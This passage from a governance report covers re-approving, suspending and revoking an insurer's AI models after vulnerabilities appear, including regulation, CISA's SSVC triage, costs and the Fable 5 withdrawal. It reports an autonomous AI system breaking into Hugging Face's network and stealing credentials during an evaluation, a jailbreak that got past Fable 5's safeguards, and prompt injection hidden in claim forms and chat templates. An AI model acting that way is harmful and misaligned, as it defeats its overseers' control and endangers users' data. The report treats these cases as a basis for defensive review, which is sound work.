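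A reasonable arrangement would combine an event rule, for a fast response, with a review every six months and an expiry date after eight months. The two extra months would give staff time to finish a late review before the model stopped running. The company could choose shorter periods for models with access to customers' data.

A review of one disclosure should not restart the six-month cycle. An engineer who has checked a PyTorch flaw has not examined whether the classifier still sorts letters accurately. If each alert restarted the cycle, a model that used a library with frequent flaws might never get a full review.

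The company also needs to test the event rule, because a broken feed produces no alerts and could be mistaken for a month without new vulnerabilities. Once a month, someone could add a fake entry to the feed for a flaw in a library the company uses and check that an alert reaches the right person.

### Events that should start a review

A useful list of events that trigger re-assessment includes changes inside the company as well as public disclosures. It also specifies a check for each event, so that staff do not repeat the whole approval every time.

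| Event | Where the company could learn of it | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A new flaw in a library, serving program or model file | CVE records, OSV, suppliers' notices | Re-match |
| Attacks that use a flaw already in the registry | CISA's catalogue | Reconsider any decision to delay a fix |
| A correction to an earlier record | A comparison with the saved record | Re-match, and review related VEX statements |
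| New scanner rules, or a flaw in the scanner | The scanner's release notes | Re-scan files of the affected format |
| A new kind of jailbreak or prompt injection | Security researchers | Re-test |
| A different file, alias target or serving image | Hash checks, providers' notices | Compare with the approved version, then re-test |
| A new tool, data source, loading option or neighbouring model | The company's own change requests | Review the setting |
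| A new use for the model's output | The model's owner | Compare error rates with the new consequences |
| An error rate above its limit | Routine monitoring | Re-test with recent inputs |
| A breach at a supplier | The supplier, news reports | Check files and replace access credentials |
| The loss of the model's owner or source repository | Staff records, a regular check of the repository | Name a new owner and secure a copy of the files |

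The company can often review its own changes before they take effect. For example, it can require a new approval before the IT department connects the staff chat model to email, or before a manager starts closing complaints automatically. An outside disclosure concerns a model already in use, so the company can only shorten the delay before it reviews the model.

Corrections to old records are easy to overlook because they do not create a new CVE number. The company should therefore check both new and edited records against the inventory.

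A breach at a supplier may not involve any published flaw in a model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset in July 2026 to break into the platform's internal network and steal credentials. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that its models had acted inside the network during an evaluation.

Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It still advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. In the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach cautions that such findings have limits. For instance, the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder was unable to alter packages.

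The insurance company could check most of its models without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. If it had saved a model's hash before July, it could compare that hash with the file on its servers and with any later copy from Hugging Face. This would not work for a model first downloaded during the break-in, because the company would have no earlier hash. In that case, the company could ask the developer for one or suspend the model's approval until it knew more.

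The company should keep such a review open until the supplier finishes its investigation. When Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, it was still examining whether the break-in had affected customers' data. By 29 July it had published a 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

### What existing rules require

Regulators want organisations to keep AI models and software under review. The three rules below differ in who must act and what they must look for, but none sets a fixed interval for reviewing an approved model.

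| Rule | Who it addresses | What calls for action | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance on model risk | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Changes in a model, its use or its performance | Depends on the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Evidence from the system's use | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duty | Manufacturers of digital products | An exploited vulnerability or severe incident | First warning within 24 hours |

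#### US bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced SR 11-7, the guidance US banks had used since 2011. Under the new guidance, each bank decides how often to validate a model, or check that it works as expected, based on factors such as the model's purpose, how often it changes and the limits of the available data.

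Under the guidance, banks should watch for changes in products, customers, activities and market conditions. This would cover the complaints classifier's trouble with pet insurance. The guidance also recommends further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. A model that matters little to the business may need only basic monitoring, including for changes that would make it more important.

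A bank may use a model before validation is complete, for instance to meet an urgent business need. It should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The insurance company could treat a model in a similar way if its approval expired before its review was finished, provided there was no evidence of a serious flaw.

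The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). If the insurance company were a bank, the guidance could cover its complaints classifier, but not its staff chat model or hosted summariser. The regulators still expect a bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

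Supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they may still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance mainly addresses financial harm from relying on a model's output, so a bank would also need a separate process for flaws such as CVE-2025-32434.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its most detailed requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include some that identify people from biometric data. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and cybersecurity. This is closer to continuous monitoring than to a yearly review.

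The Act places this duty on the provider, while an organisation that uses the system is a "deployer". The insurance company would normally be the deployer of the hosted summariser, and might supply data to its provider. But an organisation can also be a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name, according to the definitions in law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Training a model in-house could therefore give the insurer monitoring duties if the resulting system counted as high-risk.

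The same definitions include "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A company could use a similar test in its own list of events that trigger re-assessment, even for models outside the high-risk category.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain safety laws. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, which sets out the monitoring duty. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, so lists that duty as applying to some product-related systems since 2 August 2026. But providers will have little to monitor under Article 72 until the high-risk requirements apply.

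Many existing systems may stay outside these rules for longer, because the amended Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The European Union also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template and instead asked the European Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

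#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act has much shorter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

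The 24-hour period starts when the manufacturer learns of the problem from any source, including a customer complaint or press report. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the duty continues after support for a product ends, but does not require manufacturers to search all their old products for flaws. Jones Day (2026) notes that the duty also covers products sold before 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's other obligations begin. Old software can therefore fall under this duty, while an old high-risk AI system may not be subject to the AI Act's requirements.

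Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre says on its page *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that "all entities" must now report, but the Commission describes a duty on manufacturers. The insurance company would probably not have to report a flaw in a library it only uses, but it should get legal advice if it sells software that contains the library.

Manufacturers send their reports through a single platform to a national incident response team and, in most cases, to ENISA at the same time. The national team normally shares them with its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, but can delay this in exceptional circumstances. The insurance company should ask its suppliers how soon they would also notify customers.

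The reporting duty cannot replace the company's own search for disclosures, because it covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. A flaw like CVE-2025-32434, with no known attacks at first, could put the complaints classifier's approval in doubt for months before anyone had to report it under this rule.

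## What a finding does to an approval

When a re-match, re-scan or re-test finds a problem in a model that people are using, a reviewer at the insurance company has to decide whether they may keep using it. If the registry offers only "approved" and "rejected", the reviewer must either ignore the finding or remove the model before anyone knows how serious the problem is.

### Four approval states

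The company could use these four states instead:

| State | What people may do | Who may put a model in this state | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Use this version for the stated purpose in the stated setting | A reviewer from outside the team that runs the model | Results of all the required checks |
| Approved with conditions | Use it within stated limits until a stated date | The same reviewer, once the model's owner accepts the limits | A test showing that the limits work |
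| Suspended | Nothing, until the company has examined or fixed the problem | The security engineer on duty | A plausible match between a finding and the model |
| Revoked | Nothing, unless the model gets a new approval | The head of model risk | A confirmed problem that the company cannot or will not fix in this version |

Suspension needs less evidence than revocation because the company can reverse it. Restoring a suspended model should take more evidence than suspending it did. The reviewer needs proof that the fix works in the affected setting, and new test results if the fix changed the model file or the serving image. The model's owner should not decide alone to restore it, because the owner is often under pressure to get the service running again.

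Each state applies to one version in one setting, so the staff chat model could be suspended in image 4 and approved in image 9. A suspension also needs an end date. On that date, the reviewer must restore the approval, revoke it, or extend the suspension and give a reason.

Conditions work only if the company can check them. "Use with care" is too vague, but an engineer can verify "no connection to email".

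Amazon's registry has no suspended state, so a team might mark a version as rejected while it investigates. The approved version that automatically replaces the rejected one may then load through the same faulty copy of PyTorch.

### Deciding how urgent a finding is

CISA ranks vulnerabilities with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). In its guide to the method, CISA (2022) sets out five questions:

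- **Exploitation:** Are attackers using the flaw? If not, has anyone published a working demonstration?
- **Automation:** Could an attacker automate every step from finding a target to exploiting the flaw? One effective barrier, such as a login, is enough for a "no".
- **Technical impact:** Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable software?
- **Mission:** How much does the organisation's essential work depend on the software?
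- **Well-being:** Could an attack injure people, bankrupt them or do other serious harm?

CISA combines the answers on mission and well-being into one rating of importance. The rating is high if the software directly provides an essential function or if an attack could do irreversible harm, such as killing several people. It is low only if both answers are "minimal", and medium otherwise. The four possible results are:

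| Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Low importance | Medium importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
| None | No | Total | Track | Track | Track* |
| None | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| None | Yes | Total | Track | Track | Attend |
| Demonstration | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track* |
| Demonstration | No | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
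| Demonstration | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Demonstration | Yes | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

"Track" means the organisation can fix the flaw in its ordinary updates. "Track*" has the same timing but calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" requires a supervisor's attention and an earlier fix. "Act" requires senior leaders' attention and a fix as soon as possible.

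A flaw can reach "Act" only after attackers have started using it. That could be too late for a company that holds medical details, because a single successful attack might expose all of them.

CISA's method also has no "unknown" answer. Its analysts make the most reasonable assumption based on past events, and CISA acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence. The insurance company has little history of attacks on AI models, so it should mark which of its answers are guesses. It should also date its answer on exploitation, because that answer can change overnight.

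The result indicates how soon the company should fix a flaw, but not whether it should keep running the model until then. The priority doesn't even depend on whether a fix is available. According to CISA's *SSVC Calculator*, different groups can adapt the decision tree, so the company could add questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw in this setting and whether staff could use something else in the meantime.

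One possible rule would be:

| CISA's result | Attacker cannot reach the flaw | Reachable or unknown, with a substitute | Reachable or unknown, with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track or Track* | Approved | Approved with conditions | Approved with conditions |
| Attend | Approved with conditions | Suspended | Approved with conditions, if a senior manager accepts the risk |
| Act | Approved with conditions | Suspended immediately | A senior manager decides the same day |

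### Decisions for the three models

Suppose the finding for the complaints classifier is CVE-2025-32434, the first flaw in PyTorch's restrictive loading option, and the finding for the staff chat model is CVE-2026-5760, the SGLang flaw in image 4. The finding for the hosted summariser is invented. Suppose a researcher has shown that instructions hidden in a claim form can change the amount in the summary.

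| Question | Complaints classifier | Staff chat model in image 4 | Hosted summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None | Demonstration | Demonstration |
| Automatable | Yes | No, because someone at the company must load a malicious file | Yes, through the online claim form |
| Technical impact | Total | Total | Partial |
| Importance | Medium | Medium | High, because staff pay claims from the summaries |
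| CISA's result | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Reachable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute | Sorting letters by hand | The same model in image 9 | Reading the claim files |
| Decision | Approved | Approved with conditions | Suspended for payments |

The classifier keeps its approval because the company's own staff trained it and the file's hash still matches. The company can upgrade PyTorch in its next monthly update. If an employee had downloaded the file from a stranger, CISA's result would still be "Track", but an attacker might be able to reach the flaw. The company would then allow the classifier to run only in an isolated container until the upgrade. If attackers began exploiting the flaw, the result would jump from "Track" to "Act" even if nothing changed at the company.

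For the staff chat model, the conditions could be blocking `/v1/rerank` today and upgrading SGLang within two weeks. The engineer also needs to read the chat template. If the template contains hidden instructions for the model, upgrading SGLang would not help, and the company should revoke its approval of that GGUF file. A copy with a clean template would be a new version, though the reviewer could reuse many of the old results.

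The company can suspend the summariser's approval for payments only. Claims staff could still use the summariser to find documents in a long file, as long as they take the amount from the original form. If the provider later adds a filter, the company should repeat the attack with new documents before restoring that approval.

### How the EU suspends a security certificate

The European Union's EUCC scheme, which certifies the security of products such as smart cards and payment terminals, has formal rules for withdrawing a decision after a new flaw appears. Its products are ordinary hardware and software, but the problem is similar. A laboratory tests a product, a certification body issues a certificate, and someone later finds a vulnerability. According to the regulation, published by the European Commission (2025), the process then runs as follows:

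1. The certificate holder records the possible vulnerability and analyses its effect. The regulation sets no fixed deadline, but the timing must suit the flaw's seriousness and how easily attackers could exploit it.
2. If the flaw affects other certified products that contain this one, the holder warns the holders of those certificates.
3. If the product probably no longer meets the terms of its certificate, the holder reports to the certification body on the impact, the risk of an attack and any possible fix.
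4. If a fix is possible, the holder proposes one and the certification body reviews the certificate. It may suspend the certificate in the meantime.
5. If nobody can fix the flaw, the certification body withdraws the certificate. Flaws that attackers could not exploit in the product's intended environment are exempt, but the holder must keep monitoring them.

A suspension can last up to 42 days, but in justified cases a national authority can extend it to at most one year in total. The holder must tell purchasers about the suspension and publish the reasons, except for sensitive details. ENISA lists each certificate as in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired.

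The regulation also gives holders up to 30 days to propose a remedy when a product breaks the scheme's rules in other ways, but it expressly excludes vulnerabilities from that limit. A holder who neglects the duty to handle vulnerabilities can get up to 30 days to comply.

A suspended EUCC certificate remains valid, so a suspension works more like a public warning than a ban. The insurance company's suspension is stricter because it stops people from using the model. The company could still copy the 42-day limit so that a model doesn't stay suspended for months because nobody wanted to make a decision.

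The scheme also addresses the risk that a slow review will delay an urgent fix. If the certificate includes an approved patching procedure, the holder may install a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. The holder must send the patch to the laboratory within five working days. The insurance company could likewise install a fixed library at once and finish its tests afterwards, as long as it could return to the old image if the new one failed.

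The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), an amendment, classes a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability as major, which means the product must be re-evaluated. Under the amendment, a product may also need re-assessment when only the threats have changed. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate but may issue another with a different scope. A company could similarly re-approve a chat model that fails a new jailbreak test, but deny it access to customers' data.

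### Where a suspension takes effect

If an engineer changes the complaints classifier's status to "suspended" in the registry, the classifier will keep sorting letters. The server loaded the file into memory weeks ago and has no reason to look at the registry again. For the new status to have any effect, other software has to read it and refuse to do something. There are four places where this can happen:

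| Place | What the software refuses | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Download | To provide the file from the company's model store | Copies already on servers and laptops |
| Deployment | To start a new container with the model or image | Containers that are already running |
| Loading | To open a file that lacks a valid signature or current approval | Models already in memory |
| Running service | To pass requests to the model | Programs that contact the model by another route |

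When the company approves a file, it can sign the file's hash with a private key. The loading software then uses the matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered the file. Suspending the model doesn't change the file, so the signature remains valid. To block a suspended model, the loader must also check a current list of suspended models, or the signed approval must expire quickly.

For example, the registry could issue approvals that last 24 hours and renew them every day. A suspended model could then load for at most another day, even on a server that had lost its connection to the registry. But a registry failure lasting more than a day would prevent every model from starting.

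Only a control on the running service stops a model that is already in memory. The company could send all requests through a gateway, a program that forwards them to the right model, and have it reject those for suspended models. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes such a control for a hosted model. The gateway returned error code 410, which means that something is no longer available, and its automatic routing skipped the model. The company has no file to block for the hosted summariser, so it would have to use a gateway or cancel the access key.

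Once malicious code has run on the server, a gateway cannot contain it, because the code may open its own connection to the attacker. The engineer should then disconnect the server and replace any passwords or keys stored on it.

### Copies, derived models and earlier outputs

Blocking the central file leaves copies elsewhere. Download tools keep local caches, some serving images include the model file, and employees may have saved the staff chat model on their laptops. The company can search for exact copies by hash, then use its lineage records to find converted ones. It should delete the copies that programs can load but keep one in isolated storage for investigators. EUCC similarly requires certificate holders to keep a specimen of the product for at least five years after withdrawal.

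A suspended model's derivatives need a review, but suspending them all would often be excessive because only some flaws pass to them. The company can block new deployments of the derivatives until an engineer has checked whether they could have inherited the flaw that led to the suspension.

The company also has to decide what to do about the model's earlier answers. If a flaw only allowed outsiders to crash the server, those answers are probably sound. If it could have changed the answers, the company needs to check those given since the earliest date an attacker could have used the flaw.

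Suppose the hosted summariser produced 500 summaries a week for six weeks after its provider moved the alias to a faulty model. The company tests 200 of the 3,000 summaries and finds six with the wrong amount, or 3%. It should expect about 90 errors in total and could start by checking the largest payments. It also needs to know where the summaries went, because if a team used them to train another model, correcting the payments would leave the errors in that model's training data.

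### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A provider can withdraw a hosted model without asking its customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Three days later it disabled both models for everyone.

The immediate cause of the withdrawal was a legal order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off US citizens too. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) also attributes the withdrawal to an export control directive.

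The reason for the order is less certain because the public explanation comes mainly from Anthropic, which opposed the order. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. The company later said that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

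Customers received different information. Amazon's cloud service told users that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). APIYI, which resells model access, warned customers on 13 June that requests for Fable 5 would return an "unexpected error" message advising them to try again. A program that followed this advice would have kept sending requests to a model that was no longer available.

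Netlify, a web hosting company, also reported that requests to Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a copy of Netlify's incident record, shows that the company marked the problem resolved on 15 June, although Anthropic did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July. LLM Gateway returned a much clearer error, but its undated notice cites a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and does not mention export controls.

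A customer in this position had to find every program that used Fable 5, including those that reached it through another company, and move them to a different model. Amazon and APIYI both noted that Opus 4.8 was still available. A customer who had already tested and approved Opus 4.8 could have switched the same evening, while others had to choose between an untested model and an outage. The export order also raised a legal question, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on AI users' nationality.

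Customers also had a reason to re-test Fable 5 when it returned after 19 days. Anthropic had added a classifier, a separate program that checks requests, and says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A company that had approved only Fable 5 could therefore receive answers from a model it had not approved.

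Some users reported worse results. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, the benchmark group BridgeMind found that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody had independently verified this result, so a customer would have needed to measure the effect on its own work.

### Should software suspend models automatically?

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours, but an alert at the insurance company might wait all weekend for someone to read it. This is the main attraction of letting software suspend a model as soon as it finds a match. The argument has three premises:

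1. The feed is reliable, so a flaw described in it probably exists.
2. The match is correct, so the flaw affects this model in this setting.
3. Until a person can decide, leaving the model exposed would cost more than taking it out of service.

If all three are true, the company should suspend the model automatically instead of waiting for a person. Automatic suspension is worthwhile when p × E is greater than O, where p is the chance that an alert is right, E is the expected loss from an hour of exposure to a real flaw, and O is the loss from an hour's outage.

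If the feed is right 95% of the time, and 80% of the matches based on correct records are right, then p is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. For the complaints classifier, the earlier estimate of $128,000 for a year of exposure comes to about $15 an hour, so the expected loss is about $11 an hour. If sorting letters by hand costs $100 an hour, the classifier should keep running until someone reads the alert. But if attackers were already using the flaw and E rose to $2,000 an hour, the expected loss would be $1,520 an hour and automatic suspension would clearly be better.

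The first premise is weak for many feeds. The CVE record for the SGLang flaw listed a version that probably never existed, and scanners flag many harmless files. Automatic suspension would also let attackers switch off the company's models by getting a false report into the feed.

Matching creates further errors, because an image can contain a library that isn't reachable. The company could reduce these errors by having the software read its VEX statements first, but a newly disclosed flaw will not have one yet.

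The damage from an outage also depends on how many models stop together. If a flawed library is in all 12 serving images, automatic suspension could stop all 300 models at once, including some that staff would normally use as substitutes. There might not be enough people to do all the work by hand, so the total damage would probably be more than 300 times that of a single outage.

A better rule for most findings is to block new deployments automatically and let a person decide about models that are already running. A false alarm then usually only delays a launch, and the flaw cannot spread to more servers in the meantime. The company can set a deadline based on CISA's result, such as four hours for "Act". If nobody has decided by then, the software suspends the running model unless the registry lists it as having no substitute.

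This rule needs an exception for replacement containers. Cloud software often replaces crashed containers or starts more copies of a model when demand rises, and a deployment check would treat each of these as a new deployment. Blocking them could slowly shut down a service that nobody had decided to suspend. The company should allow replacements for the version already running, up to its usual number of copies.

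Immediate suspension still makes sense when there is little doubt about the match. The software can stop a model without waiting for a person if a file's hash no longer matches the approved one, or if it is identical to the hash of a file researchers have confirmed to be malicious.

### Three difficult cases

#### A false alarm

Suppose a scanner update flags 30 of the company's pickle models on a Saturday night. Fully automatic suspension would stop all 30, including the complaints classifier. Under the middle course, they would keep running while an engineer examined two or three. If the engineer found that the new rule had matched ordinary weights, as one of ModelAudit's did, the company could lift the block on the models flagged for the same reason. It should record the decision and the rule's version so that the next scan does not trigger the same investigation.

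The middle course is riskier if the alarm is real, because a malicious model could keep running all night. The deadline for a decision therefore has to apply at weekends too.

#### A jailbreak that works on every model

Suspending one chat model does little good if staff move to another with the same weakness. Anthropic similarly objected to the Fable 5 order, arguing that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its test results support the narrower point that customers who moved to Opus 4.8 had a model that could produce the same demonstration.

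No common scale exists for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people can find it

These criteria mainly measure how much a jailbreak helps someone carry out an attack elsewhere. The insurance company also needs to know what a jailbroken model could do with the company's data. A jailbreak that scored low on Anthropic's scale could still be serious if it made the staff chat model email medical records to a stranger. The company can disconnect email from all its chat models and keep them approved for office questions. If it cannot remove the dangerous access, it may have to suspend that use even though it has no replacement.

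#### A model that a hospital cannot do without

A hospital might use a model to find the most urgent brain scans, and a flaw in the model's serving software might let an attacker take control of the server. If attackers are using the flaw elsewhere, CISA's result is "Act", because the importance is high and the technical impact is total. But switching off the model could delay treatment for stroke patients.

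CISA's guide rates a fix as highly difficult if it needs exceptional downtime, reduces the system's functions below an acceptable level or might conflict with regulations. A difficult fix keeps its priority, but the hospital could act "as soon as possible" without turning off the model. It could disconnect the server from the internet, accept scans only from its own machines, and install the patch on a second server before moving the work across. A senior doctor and the head of security should decide together and set an end date for the temporary approval.

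The decision would be different if the finding were a backdoor that made the model overlook certain scans. Keeping the model running would endanger the same patients, and isolating the server would not correct the answers. Doctors would have to review the scans themselves, even if this took longer. The hospital should write and practise that procedure before it approves the model, because it will also need it if the server breaks down.

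## What it costs to keep approvals current

Keeping its 300 approvals current costs the insurance company money in five ways:

- Machine time: computers match records, scan files and run tests.
- Staff triage: people decide whether a finding affects a model and how urgent it is.
- Repair and re-approval: engineers upgrade the software or replace a file, and reviewers check the result.
- Interrupted service: staff have to manage without a model during a suspension or a failed upgrade.
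- Harm from flaws left open: attackers use a flaw before the company has fixed it.

The last two costs don't appear in any security budget, so they are easy to leave out of a calculation.

### One month at the insurance company

All the inputs in this example are assumptions. The company should replace them with its own figures.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Model files | 300, averaging 30 GB, read at 1 GB a second |
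| Behaviour tests | 600 prompts per model, at 1,500 tokens each including the answer |
| Price of running the tests | $2 per million tokens |
| Disclosures that match the inventory | 20, each in one serving image of 25 models |
| Staff time | $100 an hour |
| Flaws that need repair before the next routine update | 5, in five different images |
| Repair | 8 hours per image, then 10 minutes per model to check new test results |
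| Outages | One failed upgrade, which stops 25 models for 4 hours at $100 per model per hour |
| Exposure | 10 days for each of the five flaws, at an expected loss of $350 a day |

Reading all 300 files once takes 2.5 hours, because they hold 9,000 GB. The company has to read every byte to compute the hashes, but a scanner may need only a small part of each file. In tests by Qin and colleagues, ordinary pickle scanners took about 0.2 seconds per file, so 300 files would take about a minute.

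Re-testing every model uses 270 million tokens (300 models × 600 prompts × 1,500 tokens), which costs $540. Six hundred prompts are about enough to detect a rise in an attack's success rate from 2% to 5%. A second test of the 125 models in the five repaired images adds $225.

Staff time depends heavily on how the company counts its findings. Twenty disclosures that each affect 25 models produce 500 findings. If an engineer spends 20 minutes on each finding, triage takes about 167 hours, more than one person's full-time work for the month. But the 25 models in an image share the same copy of the faulty library, so the engineer can usually triage each disclosure once for the whole image. At 45 minutes per image, the same 20 disclosures take 15 hours.

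With one decision per image, the month's costs are:

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | $540 + $225 | $765 |
| Staff triage | 15 hours | $1,500 |
| Repair and re-approval | 40 hours of repairs and 21 hours of checks | $6,100 |
| Interrupted service | 25 models × 4 hours × $100 | $10,000 |
| Harm from open flaws | 5 flaws × 10 days × $350 | $17,500 |
| Total | | About $35,900 |

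Judging all 500 findings separately would raise the total to about $51,000. Machine time is about 2% of the bill, so the company would save little by scanning or testing less often.

The largest amount is the least certain because it relies on the $350 a day estimated earlier for the complaints classifier alone, and an image with 25 models probably puts more at risk. The total leaves out routine monthly updates and scheduled reviews, which the company would pay for even in a month with no disclosures.

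### If disclosures double or models need separate decisions

Some flaws do need a decision for each model. For example, someone would have to check each model's chat template for commands that exploit the SGLang flaw. The table shows the triage hours if none, a quarter or all of the disclosures need a decision for each model.

| Disclosures that need a decision for each model | 20 disclosures | 40 disclosures |
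|---|---|---|
| None | 15 hours | 30 hours |
| A quarter | 53 hours | 106 hours |
| All | 167 hours | 333 hours |

A few such flaws can therefore take up most of the month's triage. The company can often avoid this work by upgrading the image immediately.

A doubling of disclosures is a realistic case to plan for. High and critical disclosures doubled in a year, to 8,539 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rapid7 (2026). If the company had to triage 40 disclosures instead of 20, the cost of triage would double, but the cost of repairs might not. Ten urgent flaws spread at random over 12 images would affect about seven of them, and one upgrade could fix two flaws in the same image.

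The harm might also grow more slowly than the list. The security company VulnCheck counts the flaws that attackers are known to have used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports its figures, which show 10% more newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while new CVE records rose by 45%. Some of the newer flaws may still be added to the count, since attacks often come to light long after a flaw is published.

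### How many findings turn out to be irrelevant

The best recent measurement covers the software around AI models. *CAPE* (Podder, Koscinski and Ray, 2026) scanned the libraries installed in builds of 30 open-source applications, many of them AI agents. The scanner reported 6,138 vulnerabilities. The paper then traced which code each application could run, starting from the points where the application receives requests, and found no path to the flaw in 43.3% of cases.

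The share ranged from zero to 76.1% across projects. It averaged 27.4% for Python applications and 53.1% for applications in JavaScript and the related language TypeScript, which tend to install many tools that developers need only while building the software. The Python average is the better guide for the insurance company's serving images. At that rate, an automatic check could set aside five or six of the 20 disclosures.

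A result of "no path" may be wrong, because Python programs can choose which function to call while they run, and a tool that only reads the code may miss the call. Also, the applications are open-source projects, which may install more unused libraries than a carefully built serving image.

*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) reports results from six scanners run on ordinary software images. One scanner, Grype, reported 59.1 million findings. The study's error counts imply that it covered about 53,000 images, so Grype found an average of more than 1,000 possible flaws per image. Another scanner, Trivy, failed on about one image in five, mostly because copies running in parallel were waiting for the same cache. If the company scanned its 12 images in parallel and ignored the errors, it could leave two or three of them unscanned.

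Hugging Face's scans give a rough idea of how much work it would take to review model files. Of the 8,859 files with valid results in the sample by Qin and colleagues, 2,998 (34%) were labeled "caution" and 21 were labeled "unsafe". All 21 turned out to be harmless, as an earlier section explained. A company that required a person to examine every file labeled "caution" would therefore examine about a third of its pickle files.

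JFrog (2025) made a similar claim, reporting that more than 96% of the models labelled "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false alarms. The 21 harmless files support the claim that most such labels are wrong, but not the company's further claim that its own scanner solves the problem. JFrog criticised other scanners for flagging every Keras model that contains a Lambda layer (custom Python code), whatever the code does. But when Digregorio and colleagues tested JFrog's scanner later that year, it labelled models with harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe" and reported malicious code that wasn't there.

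JFrog's 96% is a share of alerts, not of staff hours. Ten false alarms with the same cause may take no longer to dismiss than one. The 20 and 45 minutes in the example aren't measured times either, so the company should time its own staff on a month of real findings before it hires people or buys a tool.

### How quickly companies repair flaws

The figures on repair speed all come from ordinary software. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* covers the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which includes more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025, these organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11.

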